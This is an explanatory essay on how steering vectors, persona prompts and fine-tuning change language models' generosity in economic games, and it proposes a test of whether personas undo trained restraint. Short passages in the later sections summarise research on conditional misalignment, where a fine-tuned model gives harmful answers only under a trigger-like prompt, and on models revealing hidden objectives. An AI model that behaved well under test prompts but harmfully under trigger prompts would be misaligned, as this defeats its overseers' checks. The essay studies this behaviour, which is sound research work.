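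To find the relevant features, the researchers measured how closely each feature's direction lined up with the generous–selfish difference. They repeated this for eight other pairs of prompts, which changed the sum to $20, $70 or $128, replaced "generous" with "prosocial" or "selfish" with "egoistic", or reworded the task. They kept a feature only if it was among the strongest in its layer and pointed the same way for all nine pairs. From these they took the top 2,048, which were mostly in the middle layers and peaked around layer 20.

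They then checked which of these features were active on other tasks. A group of 328 features was relatively more active on problems that need several steps of reasoning, such as school arithmetic, and another group of 327 on quicker judgements, such as whether a film review is positive. Zhang and colleagues call these System 2 and System 1 features, after psychology's distinction between slow and fast thinking, but they warn that the labels don't mean the model thinks as people do.

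To test causation, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the generous prompt but gave selected features the values they had under the selfish prompt, without changing the prompt or the model. Swapping the reasoning features lowered the average gift by 10.3 points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the two prompts. Swapping the quick-judgement features lowered it by 1.0 point, and swapping an equal number of features chosen at random from the remaining candidates lowered it by 0.6 points. Using values from the generous prompt while running the selfish one raised giving in a similar pattern.

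The random sample is a weaker control than it seems. By my calculation, about three quarters of the features it was drawn from fell below the minimum activity required on the other tasks, so many of them may have had little influence on anything. The quick-judgement features, which met that requirement, are a fairer comparison, and they also had little effect.

Zhang and colleagues found that swapping features about dividing money changed the offers substantially, while swapping emotional features had little effect. They could tell the two kinds apart because a feature's direction shows which output words it makes more likely, such as "zero" or "split" for dividing money and "hate" or "fun" for emotion. The result counts against the objection that the prompts change offers simply because "generous" is a more pleasant word than "selfish".

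### Concern for others, or half instead of nothing

These tests show that changing the features changes the offer, but not that the features represent altruism. The researchers labelled a feature as self-interested if the ten words it promoted most included one from a list containing "zero", "0" and "small", and as fair if they included "half", "50" or "equal". Many of those words are possible answers to the question. One feature in layer 28, for example, promotes "zero", "0" and "Zero". Such a feature may reflect an answer the model is already close to giving, rather than a motive that leads to it.

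In later experiments, Zhang and colleagues combined the reasoning and quick-judgement features into one steering vector and applied it with the neutral prompt. Offers rose towards an equal split at positive strengths and fell towards zero at negative ones. They then used the same vector in other games. In the trust game, an investor sends money that is tripled before it reaches the other player, who decides how much to return. The average investment was 16.4% without steering, 43.2% at strength +1 and 2.8% at strength −1. Contributions to a shared fund and offers in the ultimatum game also rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering.

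In all these roles, a larger number means more money for someone else. The ultimatum responder instead gives the smallest amount it would accept for itself. Positive steering raised this minimum, although a more generous responder might be expected to accept less. Zhang and colleagues count this as a shift towards fairness, which is reasonable, since a fair-minded responder rejects low offers. But a vector that only pushed answers from "nothing" towards "half" would have produced the same results in all these games.

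The researchers checked whether the vector changes numerical answers in general. They applied it to three puzzles, including the one about a bat and a ball that cost $12 together, and the answers hardly changed. This rules out a general disturbance, but a push towards half or zero would have little effect on puzzles with only one or two tempting answers. Dividing $100 between a safe and a risky investment would be a better check, because half is a natural answer and the choice doesn't benefit anyone else. Zhang and colleagues also ran this task, but they present the results only as plots, without interpreting them. A simpler check would be to ask the dictator how much it keeps, which should fall when the model is pushed towards generosity.

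### An altruism vector built from moral dilemmas

A vector built without money games is less prone to this problem. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built theirs from 50 moral dilemmas on topics like volunteering and helping a colleague. They generated the dilemmas with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and studied Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024.

Qwen answered each dilemma under five instructions to put others first and five to put itself first. GPT-4.1 mini rated every answer from 0 to 100 for altruism, and Sun and Zhang kept the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the selfish answer scored below 50. They averaged each answer's activations over all its tokens, subtracted the selfish average from the altruistic one, and averaged these differences over the kept pairs. Averaging over pairs removes much of what is peculiar to one dilemma or instruction.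 This gave a vector for each layer, and they used the one from layer 20 of Qwen's 28.

In a $100 dictator game, Qwen gave an average of $15 without steering and up to $55 at strength +3. Ultimatum offers also rose. None of the dilemmas asked for a division of $100, so the vector probably contains something broader than the word "half". An average above $50 is also hard to explain as a push towards an equal split.

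Negative steering worked less well. Offers fell slightly as the steering strength went down to −2, then rose again as the steering became stronger. We would expect only a small fall from a model that gives just $15 by default, because it has little room to give less. Instructions to be selfish also barely changed Qwen's altruism ratings compared with no instruction. Llama, by contrast, gave nearly half by default, and "generous" hardly changed its offer. Which of the two words has more effect may therefore depend mainly on the model's default offer.

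Offers rose again below −2, which the low default doesn't explain. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the exact opposite of altruism inside the model, so subtracting altruism wouldn't produce selfishness. The rise may also come from strong steering damaging the answers. At extreme strengths, Qwen's answers became repetitive and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and some choices no longer matched the reasoning beside them. The researchers therefore mostly confined their analysis to strengths from −3 to +3.

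### When the words change more than the offer

Steering also changed how the model justified its choices. In the dictator game, "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer at strength −3, 0.2 times without steering and 0.02 times at +3. Use of the word "kind" rose from zero at −3 to 0.02 without steering and 1.1 at +3. Qwen therefore used its most calculating language at −3, although its offers had started to rise again at that strength.

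Sun and Zhang found a similar mismatch in a game where the model decides how much to pay another player for a $100 loss it caused. Between strengths 0 and +5, the altruism ratings tripled, but the payment rose by only half. The two scales are not directly comparable, because payments are capped at $100, so one that starts above $33 can't triple. Still, a reader who saw only the ratings would expect the payment to rise more than it did.

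The clearest cases come from a vector for forgiveness, which the researchers built in the same way and used in a trust game against a partner who had previously returned nothing. As the vector's strength increased, Qwen sent less money, even though GPT-4.1 mini rated its answers as more forgiving. At high strengths, Qwen wrote about rebuilding confidence and recommended a cautious amount of around $30. Without steering, it tended to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and point out what it could gain by investing. The words and the money moved in opposite directions, which goes further than the gap between reasons and choices among Ferraz and colleagues' responders.

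Perhaps "forgiveness" in the dilemmas meant relationship advice, where caution after a betrayal sounds wise. The vector could then change the language as intended without having a definite effect on the amount sent. Anyone who uses a steering vector to make an agent bargain more generously should check the amounts it offers.

Sun and Zhang also built a vector for expecting altruism from others. It had a larger effect than the vector for the model's own altruism on Qwen's predictions of how much another player would give. Nobody in these studies built a vector for expecting rejection in the ultimatum game, but one might similarly change strategic giving without changing concern for the other player.

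### A vector from currency trading

Cook and colleagues built their vector from pairs of prompts for the currency-trading version of the dictator game. One prompt in each pair described the model as "a rationally optimizing agent" and the other as "a fair and equitable agent". They varied these phrases with synonyms and placed them in either the system prompt or the user's message. They then added the vector while Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 played the ordinary dictator game.

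Positive strengths, which point towards self-interest, moved offers towards zero, and negative strengths moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3, which gave nothing by default, moved towards an equal split when the researchers used extreme strengths. Given what happened to Qwen at such strengths, it would help to know whether Gemma's other answers still made sense. Cook and colleagues report distributions but not averages, so the size of these shifts is hard to compare with those in Llama or Qwen.

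The transfer from one wording to the other is the most interesting result because the trading prompts never mention dividing a pot, so the vector can't depend on the model recognising the dictator game. But the two phrases are not exact opposites, since an agent who cares about fairness can pursue it rationally. The vector may therefore capture the difference between technical and moral language as well as the difference in motives.

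Personas changed offers less reliably than this vector did. But the vector came from phrases that state a motive, while persona details such as a secretary's age and home town do not state one. A fair comparison would use both methods to target the same trait.

### The same trait by prompt and by vector

In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3 8B play 240 versions of a dictator game, each with different payoffs and two fixed divisions to choose from. One persona prompt named the kind of person, and a longer one also explained how such a person decides. The steering vector was the average difference between the model's activations on two sets of contrasting texts, a method called contrastive activation addition. The scores below come from a regression and measure how strongly the model's choices followed each trait.

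| Trait | No prompt or steering | Persona named | Persona explained | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0.557 | 0.547 | 0.680 | 0.880 |
| Competitiveness | 0.256 | 0.578 | 0.674 | 0.388 |
| Dislike of differences | 0.085 | 0.522 | 0.798 | 0.388 |
| Concern for the total payoff | 0.086 | 0.468 | 0.781 | 0.387 |

Naming a self-interested persona made no difference, while the vector had a large effect. For the other three traits, even the short prompt worked better than the vector. The vector also had an advantage in this test, because Wang and colleagues tried it at every layer and several strengths and had no separate set of games for checking the best combination. Their more elaborate method, which picks a different vector for each input, beat the short prompt on average over the four traits but did not beat the longer prompt.

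*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* reports a similarly mixed result for the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Steering generally worked better than a basic persona prompt across four tasks, including playing the responder in an ultimatum game, but its advantage shrank when the prompt included worked examples or asked the model to reason first.

### Blending two personas at the output

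Yeh and colleagues used interpolative decoding to adjust the strength of a persona without editing the model's activations. The method runs the model on two opposite persona prompts and combines the two predictions for the next token. It then adds the chosen token to both texts and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

The simplest version is a weighted average of the personas' probabilities for each answer. Suppose a generous persona gives "50" a probability of 80% and a selfish one gives it 10%. With equal weights, the blend gives it 45%. The weakness of this version is that it mixes the two personas' answers without finding a compromise between them. If one persona always gives $50 and the other always gives nothing, an equal blend gives $50 half the time and nothing the other half, so the average is $25 even though no single offer is $25. Yeh and colleagues found that weighted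 averages tended to jump between extremes on a personality questionnaire, so they used another version for the dictator game.

That version exaggerates the difference between the two personas:

blended score = A + λ(A − B)

A is the score the model gives a token under one prompt, B is its score under the opposite prompt, and λ (lambda) sets the strength. A standard formula, softmax, then turns the scores of all tokens into probabilities. In an invented example, "0", "25" and "50" score 0, 1 and 2 under the generous persona and 2, 1 and 0 under the selfish one. At λ = 0, the scores are those of the generous persona, which gives "50" a probability of 67%. At λ = 1, the scores become −2, 1 and 4, and the probability of "50" rises to 95%. At λ = −0.5, all three amounts are equally likely.

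The printed formula uses probabilities for A and B instead of raw scores. Used as written, it would produce almost random words near λ = 0, because softmax turns numbers between 0 and 1 into similar probabilities. I assume the experiment used raw scores or their equivalent.

The personas came from HEXACO, a personality framework that adds honesty-humility to traits much like the Big Five. Yeh and colleagues tested three of its traits in a scenario where the language model had $100 to share with a coworker.

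| Trait | Correlation with amount given | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Agreeableness | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Emotionality | −0.03 | −0.08 |

The rank correlation measures only whether a stronger trait goes with a larger gift, not whether the steps are equal. The order of the three traits matches research on people, where honesty-humility is also the best predictor of giving. Part of this match comes from the descriptions, though. The honest persona is described as never taking advantage of others and having no interest in a lavish lifestyle, which is close to telling the model not to keep the money. The result for emotionality shows that exaggerating a persona does not by itself raise the offer.

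Because the blending happens only after the last layer, these correlations don't show which internal features represent honesty or agreeableness. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest applying the same idea to earlier layers.

### Do prompts and vectors take the same route?

Steering shows that adding a certain direction to the activations changes the offer, but not that a persona prompt changes it in the same way. The prompt could work through a different mechanism, just as a driver can slow a car by changing gear instead of braking.

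*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under practical assumptions, almost no steered state is one that a prompt could produce. Roughly, prompts are made of separate tokens, so they lead to separate points in the space of possible activations, while steering can move the model anywhere in between. The paper therefore warns against treating successful steering as evidence about what prompts can do. The proof covers only exact matches, so a prompt might still produce a state close enough to the steered one to lead to the same offer.

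Finding a vector that closely imitates a prompt's effect doesn't show that it is the one that corresponds to the prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares several ways of learning such vectors, and some of them reproduced the prompt's activations well with vectors that pointed in quite different directions. To understand what a prompt does at one layer, the paper recommends replacing that layer alone while the prompt acts as usual everywhere else.

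Zhang and colleagues' activation patching follows a similar principle, which makes it the best evidence in these studies about how a persona word works. It keeps the prompt in place and takes the new activation values from another prompt the model read. Each value therefore occurs naturally, although some combinations of generous and selfish values may never do so. Swapping the reasoning features removed part of the effect of "generous", so the word must act partly through them or through something they influence in later layers. The experiment covers one pair of words in one small model from 2024, and the researchers say the features may be only part of the process.

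Sun and Zhang provide weaker evidence that prompts and steering act on the model in the same way. When they instructed Qwen to be altruistic, its activations moved along the altruism vector even without steering. Instructions to be selfish left the activations about where they were with no instruction. So the vector captures something that altruistic prompts change in the model, but this doesn't show how much of the larger offer depends on that change.

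Steering and prompting differ most when a persona requires knowledge. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) scored how well Llama 3.1 8B expressed many kinds of behaviour under each method. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9. Steering scored only 67.1 for persona archetypes and 51.4 for public figures, compared with 88.7 and 89.1 for prompting. The paper suggests that a steering vector can strengthen a tendency but is less able to supply a complex identity that the context hasn't already evoked. A vector may therefore be able to replace the word "selfish", but probably not the description of a 54-year-old secretary from which the model has to work out an offer.

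## Whether a persona can switch trained restraint on or off

A developer may want a model to bargain with restraint, claiming less than its position allows or conceding instead of pressing an advantage. The developer can train the model on examples of this behaviour, but a company that deploys it can still write a system prompt telling it to act as a ruthless trader.

To tell whether a persona switches trained restraint off, we need to compare the trained model with a copy that lacks the training. Suppose the trained model offers $50 out of $100 by default and $30 as the trader. This shows that the persona lowers offers, but the training may still have an effect. If the copy offers $30 by default and $10 as the trader, the persona lowered both models' offers by $20, and the trained model still offers $20 more than the copy. The persona would have switched the restraint off only if the trained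 model had also offered $10 as the trader, because the training would then make no difference. A persona switches restraint on if the training makes no difference by default but does under that persona.

None of the persona experiments described so far included a copy of the model without training in restraint, so they can show only that a persona changes offers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 abruptly stopped making equal offers between D2 and D3, but they might have done the same before any such training. Comparison with an untrained copy is also needed to test Ferraz and colleagues' conjecture that safety training makes models resist selfish descriptions, and to find out whether training explains why Gemma 3 gave more with a persona than without one.

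### Does training change how much a model gives?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models that answer directly with models from the same company that reason first. Each model played six games 100 times, with no persona. The table shows the average share each model gave away as dictator.

| Models | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
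| GPT-4o and o1 | 49.6% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47.3% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 48.8% | 27.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41.0% | 32.1% |

All four differences are statistically significant. GPT-4o split the money equally in 99% of trials, while o1 gave nothing in 16%.

The reasoning models gave less as dictators, but they did not consistently accept less as responders in the ultimatum game. Li and Shirado asked each model for the smallest offer it would accept. The average was 10.0% for GPT-4o and 6.8% for o1, and 9.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 7.6% for its reasoning version, but neither difference is significant at the 5% level. With reasoning, DeepSeek's average rose from 10.0% to 21.9%, and Claude's also rose.

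Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback made the models generous and that techniques for better reasoning counteract that effect. But they did not train any models, and they only assume that the two models in each pair share most of their data and methods. OpenAI released o1 seven months after GPT-4o and may have changed much else in between.

Claude's result also has a different explanation. Both columns come from the same model with a setting switched on or off, so its giving fell by 9 percentage points without any further training. GPT-4o changed in a similar way in a public goods game, where four players each decide whether to contribute 100 points to a fund that is doubled and shared equally. It contributed in 96% of trials when it answered at once, but in only 33% when Li and Shirado made it write out 15 steps of reasoning first. In one five-step trial, the last step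 was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A model can therefore become less generous by default without being retrained or given a selfish persona.

### Two copies of GPT-4o trained on different motives

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. Each copy received 400 examples of a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player decides whether to cooperate and the other sees that decision before choosing. Every example had different payoffs and a worked calculation of the best choice.

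For the "rational" copy, the best choice was the one with the highest expected payoff for itself. For the "moral" copy, it was the one that maximised

U = (1 − κ) × expected payoff + κ × payoff if the other player used the same strategy

The first part depends on what the model expects others to do. The second part represents Kant's idea that people should act only in ways they could want everyone to act. Lu and colleagues set κ at 0.5, so the two parts counted equally. In 80% of the examples, they used payoffs where the intended motive leads to a different choice than other motives, such as altruism or a dislike of inequality.

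They then tested both copies in other games, including an ultimatum game that neither had seen in training. The proposer chose between an equal split of 100 points and an unequal one ranging from 60–40 to 85–15. A rejection left each player with 10 points. The researchers also gave the untrained GPT-4o two persona prompts, one describing a purely self-interested participant and the other a participant who also considers what would happen if the other player acted the same way. The percentage for each offer comes from about 50 trials.

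| Version of GPT-4o | Proposes equal split | Accepts 40 | Accepts 35 | Accepts 30 | Accepts 25 | Accepts 20 | Accepts 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, standard prompt | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 54% |
| Untrained, self-interested prompt | 85% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74% |
| Untrained, moral prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% | 20% | 4% | 0% |
| Rational copy, standard prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 24% | 14% | 0% |
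| Moral copy, standard prompt | 100% | 67% | 72% | 66% | 60% | 26% | 2% |

Training on examples from one game changed how the responders behaved in another, but not in the intended way. The untrained model nearly always accepted 20 points, whereas the two trained copies usually rejected them. Neither motive calls for this. A responder that cares only about its own payoff should accept 15 points, because rejecting leaves it with 10, and nothing in the moral formula favours rejection.

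The rational copy's behavior as proposer is also puzzling. It always offered an equal split, which fits its stated expectation that at most half of responders would accept an unequal one. If 31% accept a split of 85–15, the proposer averages 0.31 × 85 + 0.69 × 10, or about 33 points, compared with 50 from the equal split. But the same copy also cooperated in every prisoner's dilemma when it moved first, which did not fit its expectations there. Lu and colleagues suspect that cooperation was the best first move in too many training examples. The cooperative option was called LEFT in both games, so the copy may just have learned to choose LEFT.

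In the prisoner's dilemma, training changed the second player's behavior far more than prompting did. After the other player had cooperated, the original GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time under the standard prompt and 100% of the time when told to be purely self-interested. The copy trained to be rational never cooperated. If the original model's cooperation came from OpenAI's earlier training, then the selfish persona failed to switch off that trained restraint. Checking where the cooperation came from would require a version of GPT-4o without that training. Lu and colleagues also limited each answer to 20 characters, so GPT-4o had no room to work out what self-interest required, and Li and Shirado's results suggest that room to reason matters.

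Lu and colleagues did not run the trained copies under the self-interested or moral prompt, so the experiment can't show whether a persona would undo the training. Even the standard prompt told the model to choose whatever it thought would maximise its points, so the moral copy was already acting under a mildly selfish instruction.

One of their robustness checks suggests that the prompt still matters after training. They compared the two copies with versions that lacked the identity cues introduced during fine-tuning, and concluded that the cues had little effect. But the moral version accepted 86% of unequal offers without the cues and 49% with them. For an offer of 15 points, the rates were 78% and 2%.

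### The experiment nobody seems to have run

A search found no experiments that train a model to be fair, to concede or to hold back, and then vary its persona. Some may exist but be unpublished or overlooked, since developers have obvious reasons to run them.

Experiments with finished models can be misleading without an untrained copy for comparison. In a smaller follow-up with newer models, Yadav and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a greedy persona. The model proposed an equal split when the responder was fair or greedy, but kept 89–90% of the money when the responder was selfless. A greedy proposer would do this if it expected only the selfless responder to accept a low offer. The equal splits may therefore be strategic, rather than a sign that fairness training overrode the persona. The test does not show how much Anthropic's training contributed to either result.

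### Behaviour that stays tied to its training prompt

Indirect evidence comes from research on whether a model keeps a trained behaviour when its system prompt changes. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in capitalised Spanish. The model carried both habits over to ordinary questions. They then repeated the training with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When they removed this prompt for testing, the model almost always answered in English, though it still often used capitals.

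Tan and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning changes a model more when the model was unlikely to give the example answers beforehand. A prompt that asks for Spanish already makes Spanish answers likely, so the model learns little about speaking Spanish in general. Capitals are still unlikely, so it learns to use them everywhere. Tan and colleagues call the method inoculation prompting because the prompt brings out a habit during training to prevent it later.

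A persona's name can have the same effect. In another experiment, the researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in capitals under "You are Alice." and in Spanish under "You are Bob." They then trained it on answers with both features under one of the two names. Training under Bob's name made the model much less likely to answer in Spanish under a neutral prompt, about as much as training under an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did. Alice's name had a weaker effect on capitals. So a short persona can influence what a model learns from an example, but not reliably.

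A behaviour that seems to have disappeared may return under another prompt, an effect sometimes called conditional misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 was trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. It behaved well on standard test questions but gave harmful answers when the prompt mentioned an educational purpose similar to the one in training. The pattern was less clear in GPT-4o. A test of bargaining restraint that uses only the default prompt could miss a similar change.

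A prompt can bring back a trained behaviour without repeating the training prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark a "quarantine" setting in which the model gave bad advice. Prompts that replaced the word with ordinary synonyms, or stated that the model was not in quarantine, often still led to harmful answers, although this effect varied widely between training runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models and found that the best predictor of their return was how closely a prompt's internal activations resembled those from training, ahead of similarity in wording or meaning. The evidence is only correlational, but it suggests that a persona could bring back a trained habit without sharing any words with the training prompt.

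How far a behaviour spreads also depends on the prompt used in training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a harmless example, in which researchers trained several copies of Llama-3.1-8B to mention goblins, each under a different system message. They then tested each copy under the other copies' messages. How often a copy mentioned goblins in these tests varied widely depending on the message used to train it.

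These results make it plausible that training could leave a model fair under one prompt and not another. If a developer trained a model to split money equally under "You are a generous negotiator", Tan and colleagues' explanation suggests that it might become little more generous without that prompt. The experiments are weaker evidence about a ruthless persona, because they mostly remove or imitate a prompt from training, whereas the persona would be a new prompt that pushes against the trained behaviour. Most of the behaviours tested, such as using a particular language or word, were also easier to recognise than a change of a few dollars in an offer. Tan and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on example answers, so their findings may not apply to restraint learned through reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards some answers more than others.

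### A two-by-two test

A direct test needs two versions of one model, one trained in restraint and one not, each playing with and without the persona. The average offers below, out of 100, are invented.

| | No persona | Ruthless trader |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 30 | 10 |
| Trained model | 50 | 12 |

We can measure how much of the training's effect survives with a ratio, which I will call retention:

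retention = (trained offer − untrained offer, with the persona) / (trained offer − untrained offer, without it)

In this example, training adds 20 without the persona and only 2 with it, so retention is 2/20 = 0.1, meaning the persona removes 90% of what training added. Retention of 1 would mean training adds as much with the persona as without it, and retention of 0 would mean the persona switches off the effect of training. A negative value would mean the trained model offers less than the untrained one when both are given the persona.

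The trained model's offer fell by 38 points, from 50 to 12, but the untrained model's offer also fell by 20. Only the other 18 points represent a loss of the training's effect.

"Lowering offers equally" can also mean lowering them by the same percentage. The persona cut the untrained model's offer to a third. The same cut would have lowered the trained model's offer to about 17 instead of 12, giving a retention of 0.33 instead of 0.1. A retention of 0.33 could therefore mean that the persona shrinks all offers proportionally, without acting on the training in particular. The invented result of 0.1 is lower than even this explanation predicts.

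Detecting whether a persona switches trained restraint on requires the actual offers as well as the retention ratio. Suppose the trained and untrained models both offer 30 by default, but under a diplomat persona the trained model offers 50 and the untrained one 35. The persona has brought out a trained difference of 15 points, but retention is undefined because the difference without the persona is zero.

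Lu and colleagues' pricing experiment comes closest to this design. Two copies of the same model repeatedly set prices for competing products. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. One prompt included a warning against undermining profits, while the other included encouragement to experiment aggressively and a note that lower prices usually increase sales.

| | Prompt that protects profits | Prompt that encourages competition |
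|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-4o | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| Moral copy | 1.639 | 1.436 |
| Difference | 0.199 | 0.092 |

The difference that training made is 0.199 under the first prompt and 0.092 under the second, a retention of 0.46. This is only an illustration, because the prompts are business instructions rather than personas and each combination had three runs. Neither prompt is an obvious baseline, and swapping them would give a retention of about 2.2. Lower prices also differ from bargaining restraint because they benefit customers at the rival's expense.

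### Offers near zero

The ratio is uninformative when both models offer almost nothing. Suppose a persona lowers each model's willingness to give by 60 points, from 50 to −10 for the trained model and from 30 to −30 for the untrained one. Offers can't be negative, so both models offer zero and retention is 0, even though their willingness still differs by 20 points. A milder persona might reveal the difference.

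The invented offers of 12 and 10 are close enough to zero to raise this doubt, and sampling error adds to it. If each average has a standard error of 1 point, the 2-point difference between them has a standard error of about 1.4 points and a 95% margin of error of about 2.8. Even if the 20-point difference without the persona is treated as exact, retention could be anywhere from about −0.04 to 0.24. A small difference without the persona would make the ratio even less stable.

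The choice of persona can prevent part of this problem. "You only care about your own payoff" requires a dictator to give nothing, so two models that follow it would both offer zero whatever their training. A competitive salesperson persona constrains the offer less, so training could have more effect. Researchers could also use a series of increasingly selfish personas and compare the two models where the untrained one still offers, say, 15 or 20. A dictator game that allows taking money, as in Ma's experiment, would let offers fall below zero.

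An upper limit causes the same problem. Before training, Lu and colleagues' GPT-4o proposed an equal split 96% of the time, so training could hardly raise that figure. A better starting point would be a model that gives 15% or 20% by default.

Researchers should also fine-tune the untrained comparison model, using the same number of examples in the same format but on a topic unrelated to sharing. This is because fine-tuning on any examples, whether or not they concern fairness, might change how closely a model follows a persona. Researchers should also test each persona in several wordings.

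### Would training under many personas help?

If every training example has the same system prompt, the model can learn either "make fair offers" or "make fair offers under this prompt", since both rules fit the examples equally well. Training examples that show fair offers under many personas, including selfish ones, would rule out the second rule.

Tan and colleagues' explanation suggests that selfish personas might be especially useful. A fair offer is less expected from a ruthless trader than from a philanthropist, so the trader's example should change the model more. Nobody has shown this effect for offers of money.

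The persona used in training has affected models' honesty. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit factual errors and then tested whether they would also reveal hidden objectives. Adding a persona of "uncompromising honesty" to the training prompts increased what the models revealed in two of four tasks, while a narrower instruction to admit factual errors reduced it. By analogy, a model trained as a fair-minded person might apply fairness more widely than one trained under an instruction to split money equally, though gains in two of four tasks are only modest support.

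*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) pairs some training examples with either one standard assistant prompt or a varied set of prompts, then measures how much of a desired trait the model keeps and how far an unwanted trait spreads to other prompts. Bargaining researchers could adapt this comparison by training one copy of a model to make fair offers under a single prompt and another under 40 personas, with the same total number of examples. Both copies would then play as ten new personas, since good results on the original 40 might only show that the model had memorised them.

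The researchers would also need to check that the model had not just learned to ignore personas. They could ask the ruthless trader to describe its job or recommend a film, where its character should still show. Even if the model passed, it would be less useful for simulating people, because a model that makes fair offers under every persona can't imitate a selfish proposer.
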